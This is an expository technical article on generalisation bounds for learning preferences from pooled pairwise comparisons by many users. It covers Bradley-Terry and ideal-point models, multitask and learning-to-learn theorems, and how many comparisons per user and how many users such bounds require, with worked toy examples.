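# Generalisation bounds for learning preferences from many users when new users appear at test time

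## The learning problem: pooled comparisons, seen users and new users

Preference learning is the study of how to infer what people like from their choices. The data are usually comparisons, in which one person looks at two items, such as two films or two chatbot replies to the same prompt, and picks the one they prefer. Most people find this easier than giving consistent scores, which is much of the method's appeal. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) lists ranking, recommendation, psychology and the training of large language models among the applications of preference learning. For language models, a developer fits a reward model (a function that gives every reply a number) to comparisons from many annotators, then trains the language model towards replies with a high number. Practitioners call this reinforcement learning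 from human feedback.

A developer collects comparisons from a sample of people and then serves other people. A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a fitted model can do on new cases than it did on its training data, or than the best model of its type would do. In most prediction problems a new case is a new item, but here it can be a new person, and a dataset with a hundred thousand comparisons may contain only a few dozen people.

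### Two rounds of sampling

Theorists describe the data collection as two rounds of random draws. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025), an analyst first draws a user from a population. The analyst then draws m prompts for that user and two replies to each prompt, and asks which reply the user prefers. Repeating this for N users gives Nm answers. A user might choose differently if shown the same pair of replies twice, so each answer is a coin flip whose bias depends on the user and the pair.

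Suppose, for example, that half the population picks the longer of two replies 90% of the time, while the other half picks the shorter one 90% of the time. The analyst draws three users, Ana, Ben and Chloe, and shows each of them two pairs, each with one longer and one shorter reply. Ana and Ben pick the longer reply both times, and Chloe picks the shorter one both times. The data then consist of N = 3 users with m = 2 comparisons per user, giving six answers, four for the longer reply and two for the shorter.

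Textbook learning theory assumes independent draws, and these six answers are not independent. Two answers from different people agree half the time, but two answers from one person agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so Ana's second answer mostly repeats what her first revealed. The users are independent of one another, and Ana's two answers are independent once her taste is known, but these six pooled answers hold less information about the population than six answers from six people would. In Barreto and colleagues' set-up, the prompts can also vary with the user, which is a second source of resemblance. They write the pooled likelihood as a product over independent answers when they introduce the standard model, but drop the independence assumption for their bound.

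### From tastes to answers

The standard link between tastes and answers is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each item y has a score, or reward, s(y), and the probability that a user prefers y to y′ is

$$P(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(s(y) - s(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The function σ is the sigmoid. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. The probabilities depend only on score differences, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change them.

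In the ideal point model, which Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, each user has an ideal point in the space of items and tends to prefer the nearer of two items. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *PAL* that the model becomes a Bradley–Terry model with distance-based scores if a sigmoid turns the difference in squared distances into a probability.

The toy case needs only one number, w, which is the score of the longer reply minus the score of the shorter. A pooled model has a single w for everybody, while a user-aware model has a separate w for each of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Realistic models have the same structure on a larger scale. Barreto and colleagues use one feature function for all users to compute a list of features for each reply, and each user's reward is a weighted sum of those features. The function's parameters are the shared parameters, and the few weights specific to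 each user are the user weights. In the toy case the analyst knows in advance that length is the only feature, but in practice the learner has to find the features as well.

### Loss, risk and excess risk

A loss measures how bad one prediction was. The usual choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the user's actual answer. If the model assigned 90% to one of two answers, the loss is 0.105 when the user chose that answer and 2.303 when the user chose the other. If it assigned 50% to each, the loss is 0.693 either way.

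The empirical risk of a model c is its average loss on the training comparisons,

$$\hat L(c) = \frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \text{loss of } c \text{ on answer } j \text{ of user } i.$$

A pooled model that assigns probability p to the longer reply has an empirical risk of −(4 ln p + 2 ln(1 − p))/6 on the six answers. Empirical risk minimisation means choosing the model with the lowest empirical risk from a class fixed beforehand. Here that model has p = 2/3 (w = ln 2, about 0.69) and an empirical risk of 0.637.

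The risk L(c) is the expected loss on a new comparison from a newly drawn user. In this population the longer reply wins exactly half the time overall, so the fitted model's risk is −½ ln(2/3) − ½ ln(1/3) = 0.752. This is higher than its loss of 0.637 on the sample, because two of the three sampled users prefer longer replies. The best pooled model assigns each reply a probability of 50% and has risk 0.693. The fitted model's excess risk, which is its risk minus that of the comparator (here the best pooled model), is therefore 0.059.

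A model's excess risk depends on the predictor it is compared with. A predictor that knew which kind of person it was serving would have risk 0.325, and relative to that predictor the same fitted model has an excess risk of 0.427. Two theorems that both bound "the excess risk" can therefore bound quite different quantities.

The user-aware class also needs a limit on w. Ana's answers all agree, so the w that fits her best is infinite. If the class allows only values between −2.2 and 2.2, empirical risk minimisation gives Ana and Ben 2.2 and Chloe −2.2, with an empirical risk of 0.105. If the three users really are the kinds of people they appear to be, these weights are exactly right, but the risk on new pairs from them is still 0.325. The empirical risk is lower only because none of the six answers was a slip. Published bounds rely on similar limits. Chen and colleagues require each user's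 weights to be non-negative and sum to one and assume a loss between 0 and 1, while Barreto and colleagues cap the logarithm and rescale it to that range.

### What a bound says

The analyst cannot compute the risk because the population is unknown. A bound instead states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical risk and the risk differ by at most ε. This probability is over the collection of the training data. If the data were collected many times, with new users each time, the gap would exceed ε in at most a fraction δ of the repetitions. The analyst cannot tell whether the dataset in hand is one of those. In the toy population, three users drawn at random all share one taste in a quarter of samples, so a bound that excludes those samples must have δ of at least 1/4 when N = 3. With ten users, this minimum falls to 1/512.

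For a single model chosen before the data come in, the mathematics is short. Average the losses within each user. The N averages are independent, and if losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (a standard limit on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean) gives

$$|\hat L(c) - L(c)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 users and δ = 0.05 the right-hand side is 0.136. This crude version ignores m, which Barreto and colleagues bring in through a variance term.

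But empirical risk minimisation picks the model after seeing the data, so the argument no longer applies. Suppose the six answers were fair coin flips, and the class had 64 models, one for each possible pattern of answers. Any one model, chosen in advance, matches all six answers with probability 1/64. The best of the 64 always matches them, but it still has only a one-half chance of predicting a seventh flip. The theorem therefore has to hold for every model in the class at once.

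For a finite class C, we add up the models' failure probabilities, which replaces ln(2/δ) by ln(2|C|/δ). Going from one model to a thousand raises ε from 0.136 to 0.230, because the bound depends on the size of the class only through its logarithm. The fitted model's excess risk against the best model in the class is then at most 2ε. Its risk is at most ε above its empirical risk, which is no higher than the best model's empirical risk because the learner minimised it. The best model's empirical risk is in turn at most ε above its risk.

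Most classes are infinite, so theorists measure their size with a covering number. For a tolerance α, this is the size of the smallest subset of the class such that every model in the class has a model in the subset whose loss differs from its own by at most α, for every user, pair and answer. The covering number replaces |C| and adds a small error proportional to α. With a single w between −2.2 and 2.2 and a tolerance of 0.1, 22 evenly spaced values suffice. With a separate w for each of three users, the same spacing gives 22³ = 10,648 points, and the logarithm of the number of points is three times as large.

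Rademacher complexity instead measures how well a class of models can fit noise. Each training case gets a random +1 or −1, and the model whose predictions agree best with those signs is scored from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The complexity is the average of this score over all the random signs. For models that only name a winner in each of the six toy comparisons, the class with just "always longer" and "always shorter" scores 0.31, the class that lets each user have their own rule scores 0.5, and the class with all 64 patterns scores 1. In their proof that uses Rademacher complexity, Barreto and colleagues attach one sign to each user's average loss, because only the users are independent. The toy data would then have three signs rather than six.

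### What a pooled fit recovers

Without names, the six answers are just a tally of four to two. Identical people who each pick the longer reply two times in three could have produced the same tally. A pooled model therefore cannot distinguish disagreement between people from indecision within each person, and more data of the same kind will not help. Barreto and colleagues describe this as an implicit assumption of the standard loss, which treats the probability of preferring y to y′ as its average over users, as if there were a single user with the average preference. If 51% of people want one reply and 49% want the other, always serving the more popular reply means the 49% never get the one they want.

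A model fitted to pooled comparisons may misrepresent even the average preferences. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, minimising the Bradley–Terry loss yields the closest Bradley–Terry approximation to the pooled preference probabilities. Closeness is measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions, weighted by how often each pair comes up. If some set of scores reproduces the pooled probabilities, the fit finds it, but there may be no such set. Suppose three equal groups rank three items A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce these preferences, because A would have to score above B, B above C, and C above A. If the pairs are equally common, the pooled fit gives all three items the same score and predicts 50% for every pair,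 although every person has a firm ranking.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, treat the annotator's identity as hidden context, meaning information that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input. They prove that a pooled fit ranks items by Borda count, the average probability of beating the other items. The theorem assumes unlimited data, uniformly chosen pairs and an unrestricted score function with a small penalty on large scores. This ranking can fail to reflect how strongly users feel. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from skipping the information and 20% lose 10. Including the information benefits users by 1.2 units on average, but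 the pooled model ranks it lower because it loses four comparisons in five.

On the data side, this is easy to remedy by keeping a non-identifying label that records which answers came from the same person. How these labels can be used depends on which users the model has to serve.

### Three things to predict

Ana may come back with a pair she has not judged before. The model already has a weight for her, so only the pair is new. Barreto and colleagues call this intra-user generalisation.

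If Dana arrives instead, she has no weight, because she gave no training data and has answered nothing yet. Chen and colleagues suggest starting with the average of the seen users' weights. In the toy population, no predictor can get Dana's risk below 0.693, however many users the analyst saw in training, because nothing observed so far distinguishes her from anyone else.

The remaining case is Dana after she has answered r comparisons. The learner holds the shared parameters fixed and fits only her weights, which is called adaptation. In Barreto and colleagues' architecture, this is an ordinary logistic regression with only a few weights to fit. They apply their general bound to new users by treating the r answers and the fitting step as part of the model. A predictor that already knew the two kinds of people in the toy population, and their shares, could reduce Dana's risk from 0.693 to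 0.47 after one answer, 0.41 after two, and towards 0.325 with more answers. A real learner has to learn this information from the N seen users, so a bound for this case must cover both the error in the shared parameters and the error in weights fitted to r noisy answers.

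## Learning from a sample of tasks, 2000 to 2016

Researchers developed a theory of adapting to a new user like Dana long before anyone trained chatbots on comparisons. They wrote about tasks, such as recognising a particular face or handwritten letter. Each task has its own examples but shares some structure with the others. The same is true of users, so the theorems also apply with "user" in place of "task".

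### Choosing a hypothesis space

*A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2011; first published in 2000) defines a task as a probability distribution over inputs and outputs. For preferences, the input is a pair of items and the output is the user's answer. An environment is a probability distribution over tasks, here the population of users. The learner receives N tasks from the environment and m examples of each, as in the two rounds of sampling above.

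An ordinary learner picks one predictor from a fixed class, which Baxter calls a hypothesis space. Baxter's learner instead picks a hypothesis space from a family of them, and that space must contain good predictors for tasks outside the training sample. In a preference model, each setting of the shared parameters defines a hypothesis space, made up of the predictors obtained by varying the user weights.

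Suppose the analyst in the toy population does not know which feature drives people's answers. Every pair contains a longer reply and a more formal one, and the two properties are unrelated. One hypothesis space contains every predictor that scores replies by length, with any weight between −2.2 and 2.2. The other does the same with formality. Baxter judges a space S by how well its best predictor for each user does, averaged over the population:

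$$L(S) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}\Big[\min_{c \in S} L_{\text{user}}(c)\Big].$$

For length this is 0.325, because each user's best weight is in the space. For formality it is 0.693, because the best any weight can do is guess. The learner sees only the empirical counterpart,

$$\hat L(S) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{c \in S} \hat L_i(c),$$

where $\hat L_i$ is the average loss on the m answers from user i. Baxter points out that this estimate is biased. It takes the best fit to each user's answers, slips included, so on average it comes out too low.

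### Why users and comparisons need separate conditions

With m = 1, each user's single answer always agrees with some weight, whichever feature the space uses, so both spaces have an empirical loss of 0.105. Because of this bias, empirical loss cannot distinguish the two spaces, however many users are sampled.

With m = 2 and unlimited users, the empirical loss settles at 0.211 for length and 0.399 for formality. The learner now picks the right feature, but both values are still well below the true losses, and only more comparisons per user can close that gap.

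Having too few users causes a different problem. Suppose one person in ten judges replies by formality instead of length. A random sample of three users will include no such person 73% of the time. A learner then cannot tell from their answers, however many they give, that formality matters to anyone.

Baxter's main theorem accordingly has one condition for each number. If

$$N \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,C_{\text{users}}(\varepsilon/32)}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\}$$

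and

$$m \ge \max\left\{\frac{256}{N\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{8\,C_{\text{answers}}(\varepsilon/32)}{\delta},\ \frac{64}{\varepsilon^2}\right\},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every space in the family satisfies $L(S) \le \hat L(S) + \varepsilon$. Both C's are covering numbers, taken for the least favourable distribution. To compute C_users, associate each space with the function that gives, for every possible user, the lowest risk the space can achieve for that user, and cover the set of those functions. C_answers covers the average losses of N predictors, one per user, that all come from the same space.

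The condition on N, the number of users, does not depend on m, the number of examples per user, because it concerns only whether N users would represent the population if the analyst knew each of them perfectly. The number of examples required per user does depend on N, since users who share a space divide among themselves the data needed to find it.

Nobody should use the constants to plan a study. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the theorem demands about 130,000 users even if the family has a single space and there is nothing to choose. The rates are more informative. Baxter works them out for a neural network with W shared parameters that computes k features, and k + 1 weights per task on top. Leaving out ε, δ and constants, the sufficient numbers are

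$$N \sim W, \qquad m \sim k + \frac{W}{N}.$$

Baxter (1995), in *Learning Model Bias*, had already reported a rate of this form for m, the number of comparisons needed from each user. It is the number of weights specific to each user, k, plus the number of shared parameters, W, divided by the number of users, N. With W = 10,000 and k = 10, this gives 10,010 comparisons for a single user, 110 each for 100 users, and 11 each for 10,000 users. A new user then needs only about k comparisons, since the shared parameters stay fixed.

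The requirement on N is much harder to meet. Taken literally, it means the number of users must be about as large as the number of shared parameters, so a reward model with a billion shared parameters would need something like a billion raters. But this is only an upper bound on what a learner needs, and Baxter could not prove that so many tasks are ever necessary. He suspected that the bound was loose, and cited an experiment in which features learned from 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify some 2,600 others, although the features had several hundred thousand parameters.

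The guarantee is also an average over users, so some of them may have a high loss. Baxter limits their share with Markov's inequality. If the bound on L(S) is 0.1, at most one user in five can have a best achievable loss of 0.5 or more. L(S) measures the loss with each new user's best weights, and Baxter covers the problem of finding those weights from r answers in a separate theorem.

### One representation, many predictors

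*The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015; journal version 2016) gives a single bound that includes both the error in the shared representation and the error in fitting a new user. It also replaces Baxter's covering numbers with a sharper tool, which removes a logarithmic factor from his rates. The first application it lists is modelling users' preferences for products.

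Every predictor in their model has the form f(h(x)). The representation h turns an input x into k numbers and is the same for all tasks. The specialised predictor f turns those numbers into a prediction for one task. In a reward model, h corresponds to the shared features and f to one user's weights. The learner chooses h from a class $\mathcal H$ and one f per user from a class $\mathcal F$ by minimising

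$$\frac{1}{Nm}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ell\big(f_i(h(x_{ij})),\,y_{ij}\big).$$

The loss ℓ lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction does. The functions in $\mathcal F$ have slope at most λ.

Multitask learning and learning-to-learn can use the same training run, but they differ in which users the model serves afterwards. In multitask learning, the learner keeps the fitted representation ĥ and all N predictors, and continues to serve the same N users, who need not come from any population. In learning-to-learn, the learner keeps only ĥ and adapts to new users from the same environment. Ana, Ben and Chloe belong to the multitask setting, and Dana belongs to learning-to-learn.

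### The theorem for new users

The risk $\mathcal E(h)$ of a representation $h$ is the average loss on one more answer from a new user, after choosing the $f$ in $\mathcal F$ that best fits m answers from that user. The average is over the draws of the user and all the answers. The new user gives as many answers as each seen user did, so r = m. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover a service that asks each rater for 500 comparisons and each customer for 10.

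The comparator is

$$\mathcal E^* = \min_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}\Big[\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f(h(X)),Y\big)\Big].$$

This oracle is strong because it has both the best representation for the population and the best f for each new user, without fitting to noisy answers. In the toy population, a learner that already has the right feature but must fit Dana's weight to two answers has a risk 0.084 above the oracle's, and adding more seen users cannot reduce that gap.

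Maurer and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the training data,

$$\mathcal E(\hat h)-\mathcal E^* \;\le\; \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\lambda\,G}{N\sqrt{m}} \;+\; \sqrt{2\pi}\,Q'\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb E\,\|h(X)\|^2}{m}} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}.$$

G is the Gaussian average of the representation class, a relative of Rademacher complexity. Give every feature of every training input its own standard normal random number, multiply each feature value by its number, and add up. G is the largest total that any h in the class can reach, averaged over the random numbers:

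$$G = \mathbb{E}_\gamma \sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\sum_{i,j,l}\gamma_{ijl}\,h_l(x_{ij}),$$

where i runs over users, j over comparisons and l over features. Q′ measures in a similar way how well the specialised predictors can fit noise on one user's m inputs:

$$Q' = \sup_{v\neq 0}\frac{1}{\|v\|}\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\gamma_j f(v_j),$$

where v is a list of m feature vectors. If f is a weighted sum whose weight vector has length at most B, both λ and Q′ are at most B. The expectation of ‖h(X)‖² is over a random comparison from a random user.

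That expectation depends on the unknown population, so the theorem has a second version that an analyst can compute from the training data. In this version, the middle term becomes √(2π) Q′/(Nm) times the sum over users of the largest ‖h(X_i)‖ that any representation h gives on user i's inputs, and the last term becomes 5√(ln(8/δ)/N).

The term with G bounds the error from learning the representation. For many common classes, G grows like √(Nm), so the m cancels and the term is of order 1/√N. The middle term bounds the error from fitting one user's predictor and falls as 1/√m. The last term allows for an unlucky sample of users and does not depend on m. Chen and colleagues use this framework for their 2025 bound on unseen users.

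### Why the number of users keeps a term to itself

For a fixed set of users, Maurer and colleagues compare the fitted model's average risk over the N users with the lowest average that one h and N separate predictors could achieve. Their bound has the same three parts but different rates:

| Source of error | Same N users, new comparisons | New users |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the shared representation | 1/√(Nm) | 1/√N |
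| Fitting one user's predictor | 1/√m | 1/√m |
| Chance in the sample | 1/√(Nm) | 1/√N |

If the users are fixed, only their answers are random. All Nm answers are then independent, and each one provides evidence about the shared representation for the same people it will serve. Collecting ten times as many comparisons per user therefore helps in learning the representation as much as having ten times as many users.

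For new users, the quantity to estimate is an average over the population, and each seen user is one draw from that population. The proof reduces each of the N seen users to a single number, the lowest average loss that h allows on that user's m answers. Increasing m makes each number a more accurate measure of its user, but it does not increase the number of users sampled.

Maurer and colleagues illustrate the point with an extreme environment in which each task consists of one input with one fixed output. For preferences, this would mean that each user only faces one pair and always gives the same answer. Asking a user again repeats the same data point, so N users with a thousand answers each provide only N distinct data points. Because the theorem must also hold for this environment, increasing m cannot help with learning the representation in general. Real users are more varied, and later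 theorems get better rates by assuming task diversity.

The proof splits the error for a new user into two gaps. The first is between the user's true risk and the loss on that user's own m answers, and it gives the 1/√m term. The second is between the average fitted loss on the N seen users and the expected fitted loss for a new user. Slepian's lemma, a comparison inequality for Gaussian processes, bounds this gap. Changing the representation changes a user's fitted loss by at most λ/√m times the Euclidean distance between the old and new feature values on that user's inputs. Averaging over users divides the factor 1/√m by N, which gives the denominator N√m beneath G.

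The training loss of ĥ is no higher than that of the oracle's representation, because the learner chose ĥ to minimise it. On average, the oracle's representation has a lower loss on the m answers used for fitting than the oracle has on fresh answers, because the fit can match some of the noise in those m answers.

### What the rates mean in numbers

Take linear features, with inputs spread evenly over the unit sphere in D dimensions. The theorem then gives

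$$\sqrt{2\pi}\,B\left(\frac{k}{\sqrt N}+\sqrt{\frac{k}{Dm}}\right)+\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(4/\delta)}{N}}.$$

With D = 100, k = 5, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.66 for 1,000 users with 50 comparisons each. Quadrupling the total number of comparisons lowers the bound to 0.62 if the same users make them, and to 0.37 if four times as many users make 50 each.

Setting B = 1 is optimistic, though. Maurer and colleagues note that B must grow in proportion to √D for the model to fit the training data well. With B = 10, the representation term alone is nearly 4 for a thousand users, which makes the bound useless because the loss cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 1.6 million users.

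Sharing a representation can still give lower error than learning each user separately. The error of separate learning has a known lower bound when each user's answer depends only on which side of a plane through the origin the input falls. In that case, any method that sees one user at a time and does not depend on the choice of coordinates must misclassify a substantial share of new inputs whenever m is below D. For D = 1,000 and m = 100, the share is at least 28% with probability 0.95. If the users' planes share a k-dimensional structure, learning with a shared representation requires m to be well above k, rather than D. Maurer and colleagues consider sharing safe when k ≪ m ≪ D and N ≫ k²D. If the inputs themselves have only about k dimensions, they see no point in the extra computation that sharing requires.

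They also ran simulations with D = 50, two or five true features, and N and m each between 5 and 150. After training, they tested the learned representation on 50 new tasks and compared it with learning each task alone. The shared representation did better when there were many tasks with few examples each, roughly as the theory predicts. But to plot the same comparison from the theory, they had to set D to 100,000 and let N go as high as 10¹¹. They attributed this partly to loose estimates in the upper and lower bounds.

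## Bounds for a fixed set of users, 2020 to 2025

Maurer and colleagues' bound for a fixed group of users applies to any kind of task. Between 2020 and 2025, researchers in preference learning worked out how many comparisons each user in such a group must answer before a model can predict their choices on new pairs.

### A shared distance and one ideal point per user

In the ideal point model, a user prefers whichever of two items is nearer to their ideal point, so the prediction depends on how the analyst measures distance. Suppose each reply has two features, length and formality, and Ana's ideal point is (1, 0). Replies at (1, 1) and (0, 0) are equally far from it by ordinary distance. But if squared differences in length count four times as much as squared differences in formality, the first reply is nearer, with a squared distance of 1 against 4. The analyst doesn't know these weights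 and has to learn them from the comparisons.

The squared Mahalanobis distance from an item x to an ideal point a is (x − a)ᵀM(x − a), where M is a symmetric D × D matrix that never produces a negative squared distance. Its diagonal entries weight the features, and its other entries let features interact. In 2020, Austin Xu and Mark Davenport published a method for learning both M and a single user's ideal point from that user's comparisons. The method did well in experiments but had no guarantees. In *One for All* (2022), Canal, Mason and colleagues extended the problem to N users who share M but have separate ideal points, and proved bounds for it.

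When user i compares items $x_l$ and $x_r$, the difference between the two squared distances is

$$\Delta_i = x_l^\top M x_l - x_r^\top M x_r - 2a_i^\top M(x_l - x_r),$$

because the term $a_i^\top M a_i$ appears in both distances and cancels. A negative value means that the user prefers $x_l$. The last term multiplies two unknowns, M and $a_i$, which makes the fitting problem hard. Setting $v_i = -2Ma_i$ removes the product:

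$$\Delta_i = x_l^\top M x_l - x_r^\top M x_r + v_i^\top(x_l - x_r).$$

This is linear in M and $v_i$, so with a convex loss the learning problem is convex and every local minimum is global. For Ana, $v = (-8, 0)$ and Δ = 5 − 0 − 8 = −3, which matches 1 − 4. If M is invertible, the analyst can recover the ideal point afterwards as $a_i = -\tfrac12 M^{-1}v_i$.

### Counting the unknowns

Suppose users could report Δ exactly, instead of only naming the nearer item. Each answer would then be one linear equation. M has D(D + 1)/2 separate entries and each $v_i$ has D, so the analyst needs at least D(D + 1)/2 + ND equations in total. Per user, that is an average of

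$$D + \frac{D(D+1)}{2N}.$$

With D = 100, a single user would have to answer 5,150 questions. A hundred users would need to answer about 151 each, and 10,000 users about 101 each. Canal and colleagues construct a set of questions that meets this minimum. Each user must answer at least D questions, however many other users there are, because $v_i$ affects only user i's answers. The questions must also involve at least 5,151 different items, which could be inconvenient in practice.

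### The bound for noisy answers

Real users only say which item they prefer, and sometimes they slip. In the main theorem of Canal and colleagues, the analyst repeatedly draws a user and a pair of items at random, so m is now the average number of comparisons per user. The learner minimises the empirical risk subject to three limits. The root of the sum of M's squared entries is at most $B_M$, each $v_i$ has length at most $B_v$, and no Δ exceeds γ in size. If the items have length at most 1 and the loss is convex with slope at most 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

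$$L(\hat M,\hat v)-L(M^*,v^*) \le 16\sqrt{\frac{(B_M^2+NB_v^2)\,\ell}{Nm}} + \frac{8\sqrt2}{3}\,\frac{\sqrt{B_M^2+NB_v^2}\;\ell}{Nm} + \gamma\sqrt{\frac{8\ln(2/\delta)}{Nm}},$$

where ℓ = ln(D² + D + 1). The risk L here is the expected loss on a random pair shown to one of these N users, rather than to someone from a wider population. The comparator (M*, v*) minimises that risk within the same limits, so it knows the N users as well as unlimited comparisons could reveal them.

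If the entries of M and $v_i$ have a typical size of 1, then $B_M$ = D and $B_v$ = √D. Without constants and logarithms, the bound becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+DN}{Nm}} = \sqrt{\frac{D}{m}+\frac{D^2}{Nm}}.$$

The D/m term comes from learning each user's own ideal point, and the D²/(Nm) term comes from learning the shared distance from all N users' comparisons. Once N reaches D, the second term is no larger than the first, so the rate is √(D/m) up to a constant and each user needs about D comparisons. Chen and colleagues instead ask for N of order D² when they quote this result. That reduces the second term to about 1/m, but N of order D is already enough for the √(D/m) rate. Their appendix also gives the limiting rate as √(D/N), which looks like a slip, since the algebra gives √(D/m) and they go on to conclude that each user needs about D comparisons.

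Canal and colleagues tested the model on real answers from 48 people who had judged every pair of 37 colours. Each colour had three features: lightness, red versus green, and blue versus yellow. Learning the distance gave clearly better predictions than assuming the ordinary one. With fewer than 20 pairs per person, a shared distance also predicted slightly better than a separate distance for each person, but with many more pairs the separate distances predicted better. This roughly fits the number of unknowns, which is nine per person in the separate model and just over three in the shared one, so sharing helps when data are scarce. With enough data, sharing makes predictions worse if people weigh the features differently. The theorem doesn't account for this loss because it compares the learned model only with models that also use a single distance for everyone.

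Good predictions also don't guarantee that the fitted M is close to the true one. Canal and colleagues prove separately that the errors in M and the $v_i$ shrink as comparisons accumulate, provided the model generated the answers and enough items are in general position. That bound contains a factor that depends on the geometry of the items, and they leave open how this factor scales with D.

### Mixtures of prototypes

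A hundred comparisons is a lot to ask of each person, and language-model representations often have thousands of dimensions. Chen and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by assuming that users' tastes resemble one another. Their model has K prototypes, each an ideal point for a typical taste, and every user's ideal point is a weighted average of them. All users share the prototypes, so each user's only individual parameters are K non-negative weights that sum to one. In the linear form, $v_i = Qw_i$, where Q is a shared D × K matrix and $w_i$ holds user i's weights.

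Their first theorem assumes that K is smaller than both N and D, that the loss lies between 0 and 1 and has slope at most 1, and that the items in each pair are independent uniform draws from the unit sphere. With $B_v$ now limiting the columns of Q, the excess risk for the N seen users is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

$$12\sqrt{\frac{B_M^2+\left(\frac{KN}{D}+K\right)B_v^2}{Nm}}\;\ln(N+D)+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{Nm}}.$$

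With the same sizes as before, and again without constants and logarithms, this is

$$\sqrt{\frac{D^2+KD+KN}{Nm}}.$$

For large N it approaches √(K/m), so each user needs about K comparisons instead of D. Take D = 100, K = 5 and N = 10,000. The bound for separate ideal points is √(101/m), and the bound for mixtures is √(6.05/m). An error of 0.5 then takes about 404 comparisons per user in the first case and about 24 in the second. The saving depends on having enough users to share the cost of M:

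| Seen users N | Comparisons per user, separate ideal points | Comparisons per user, mixtures of 5 prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 800 | 440 |
| 1,000 | 440 | 62 |
| 10,000 | 404 | 24 |
| 100,000 | 400 | 20 |

The gain comes from one step in the proof. Both bounds use Rademacher complexity, with a separate random sign for each of the Nm answers. Column i of the D × N matrix X is the sum of user i's item differences $x_l - x_r$, each multiplied by its sign. Column i of the D × N matrix V is the user's vector $v_i$. The users' part of the complexity is the largest possible value of ⟨V, X⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by Nm.

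When users have separate ideal points, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds $\langle V, X\rangle$ by the length of $V$ times that of $X$, where length means the square root of the sum of squared entries. The length of $V$ is at most $B_v\sqrt{N}$ and that of $X$ is typically $\sqrt{2Nm}$, which produces the $D/m$ term.

With mixtures, V = QW, where the columns of W are the users' weights. The columns of V lie in a space of at most K dimensions, so V has at most K non-zero singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along its principal directions). Chen and colleagues use a different inequality here to bound ⟨V, X⟩ by the sum of V's singular values times the largest singular value of X. The sum is at most √K times the length of V. The largest singular value of X is small because uniformly distributed items spread the noise evenly over all D directions. Up to a logarithm,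 it is about √(Nm/D + m), whereas the length of X was √(2Nm). Since V has at most K directions, it can match only a small part of this noise. In the example, the users' share of the squared error falls from 100/m to 5.05/m, while the share from M stays at 1/m.

If all the item differences pointed the same way, the largest singular value of X would equal its Frobenius norm, and this step would not improve the bound. The result therefore depends on the uniform-sphere assumption, which real embeddings may not satisfy.

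Chen and colleagues also restate the older bound for their own setting. It has a factor of 6 and no logarithm, whereas the mixture bound has a factor of 12 ln(N + D). With those factors included, an error of 0.5 in the example takes about 14,500 comparisons per user under the older bound and almost 300,000 under the mixture bound. The older bound also applies to mixtures, since every mixture model is also a model with separate ideal points, and it gives the stronger guarantee here. For K = 5, the mixture bound cannot be stronger until there are tens of millions of users, whatever the value of D. The mixture theorem is therefore better evidence of how the required number of comparisons scales than of how many to collect.

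It also measures excess risk against the best mixture of K prototypes. If people's tastes don't fit K prototypes, even the best mixture predicts badly, and the bound doesn't include that error. Choosing a smaller K tightens the bound but can make the model's predictions worse.

Canal and colleagues had already obtained a similar saving with a simpler distance. If M has rank q, every $v_i$ lies in the same q-dimensional space, and the rate for normally distributed items is √((Dq + Nq)/(Nm)). Each user then needs about q comparisons. Their proof requires N to be of order D², though they believe order D should be enough.

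### Shared features and clusters

Ideal points are not essential to any of this. In Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, each user's reward is a weighted sum of k features, which the learner must find, as in Barreto and colleagues' architecture. Instead of prediction error, they bound the reward that a user loses when a developer trains a language model on that user's estimated reward function. For each seen user, without constants, the loss is at most

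$$C\sqrt{\frac{k\ln \mathcal N}{Nm}+\frac{k+\ln(N/\delta)}{m}}.$$

Here $\mathcal N$, a relative of the covering number, measures the size of the class of reward functions for all N users together. C is large if the training comparisons rarely include the kinds of replies that a good model would give. When the features are linear functions of a D-dimensional representation, ln $\mathcal N$ is about Dk + Nk, compared with ND if every user has a separate model. With D = 100, k = 5 and N = 10,000, these are about 50,500 and 1,000,000.

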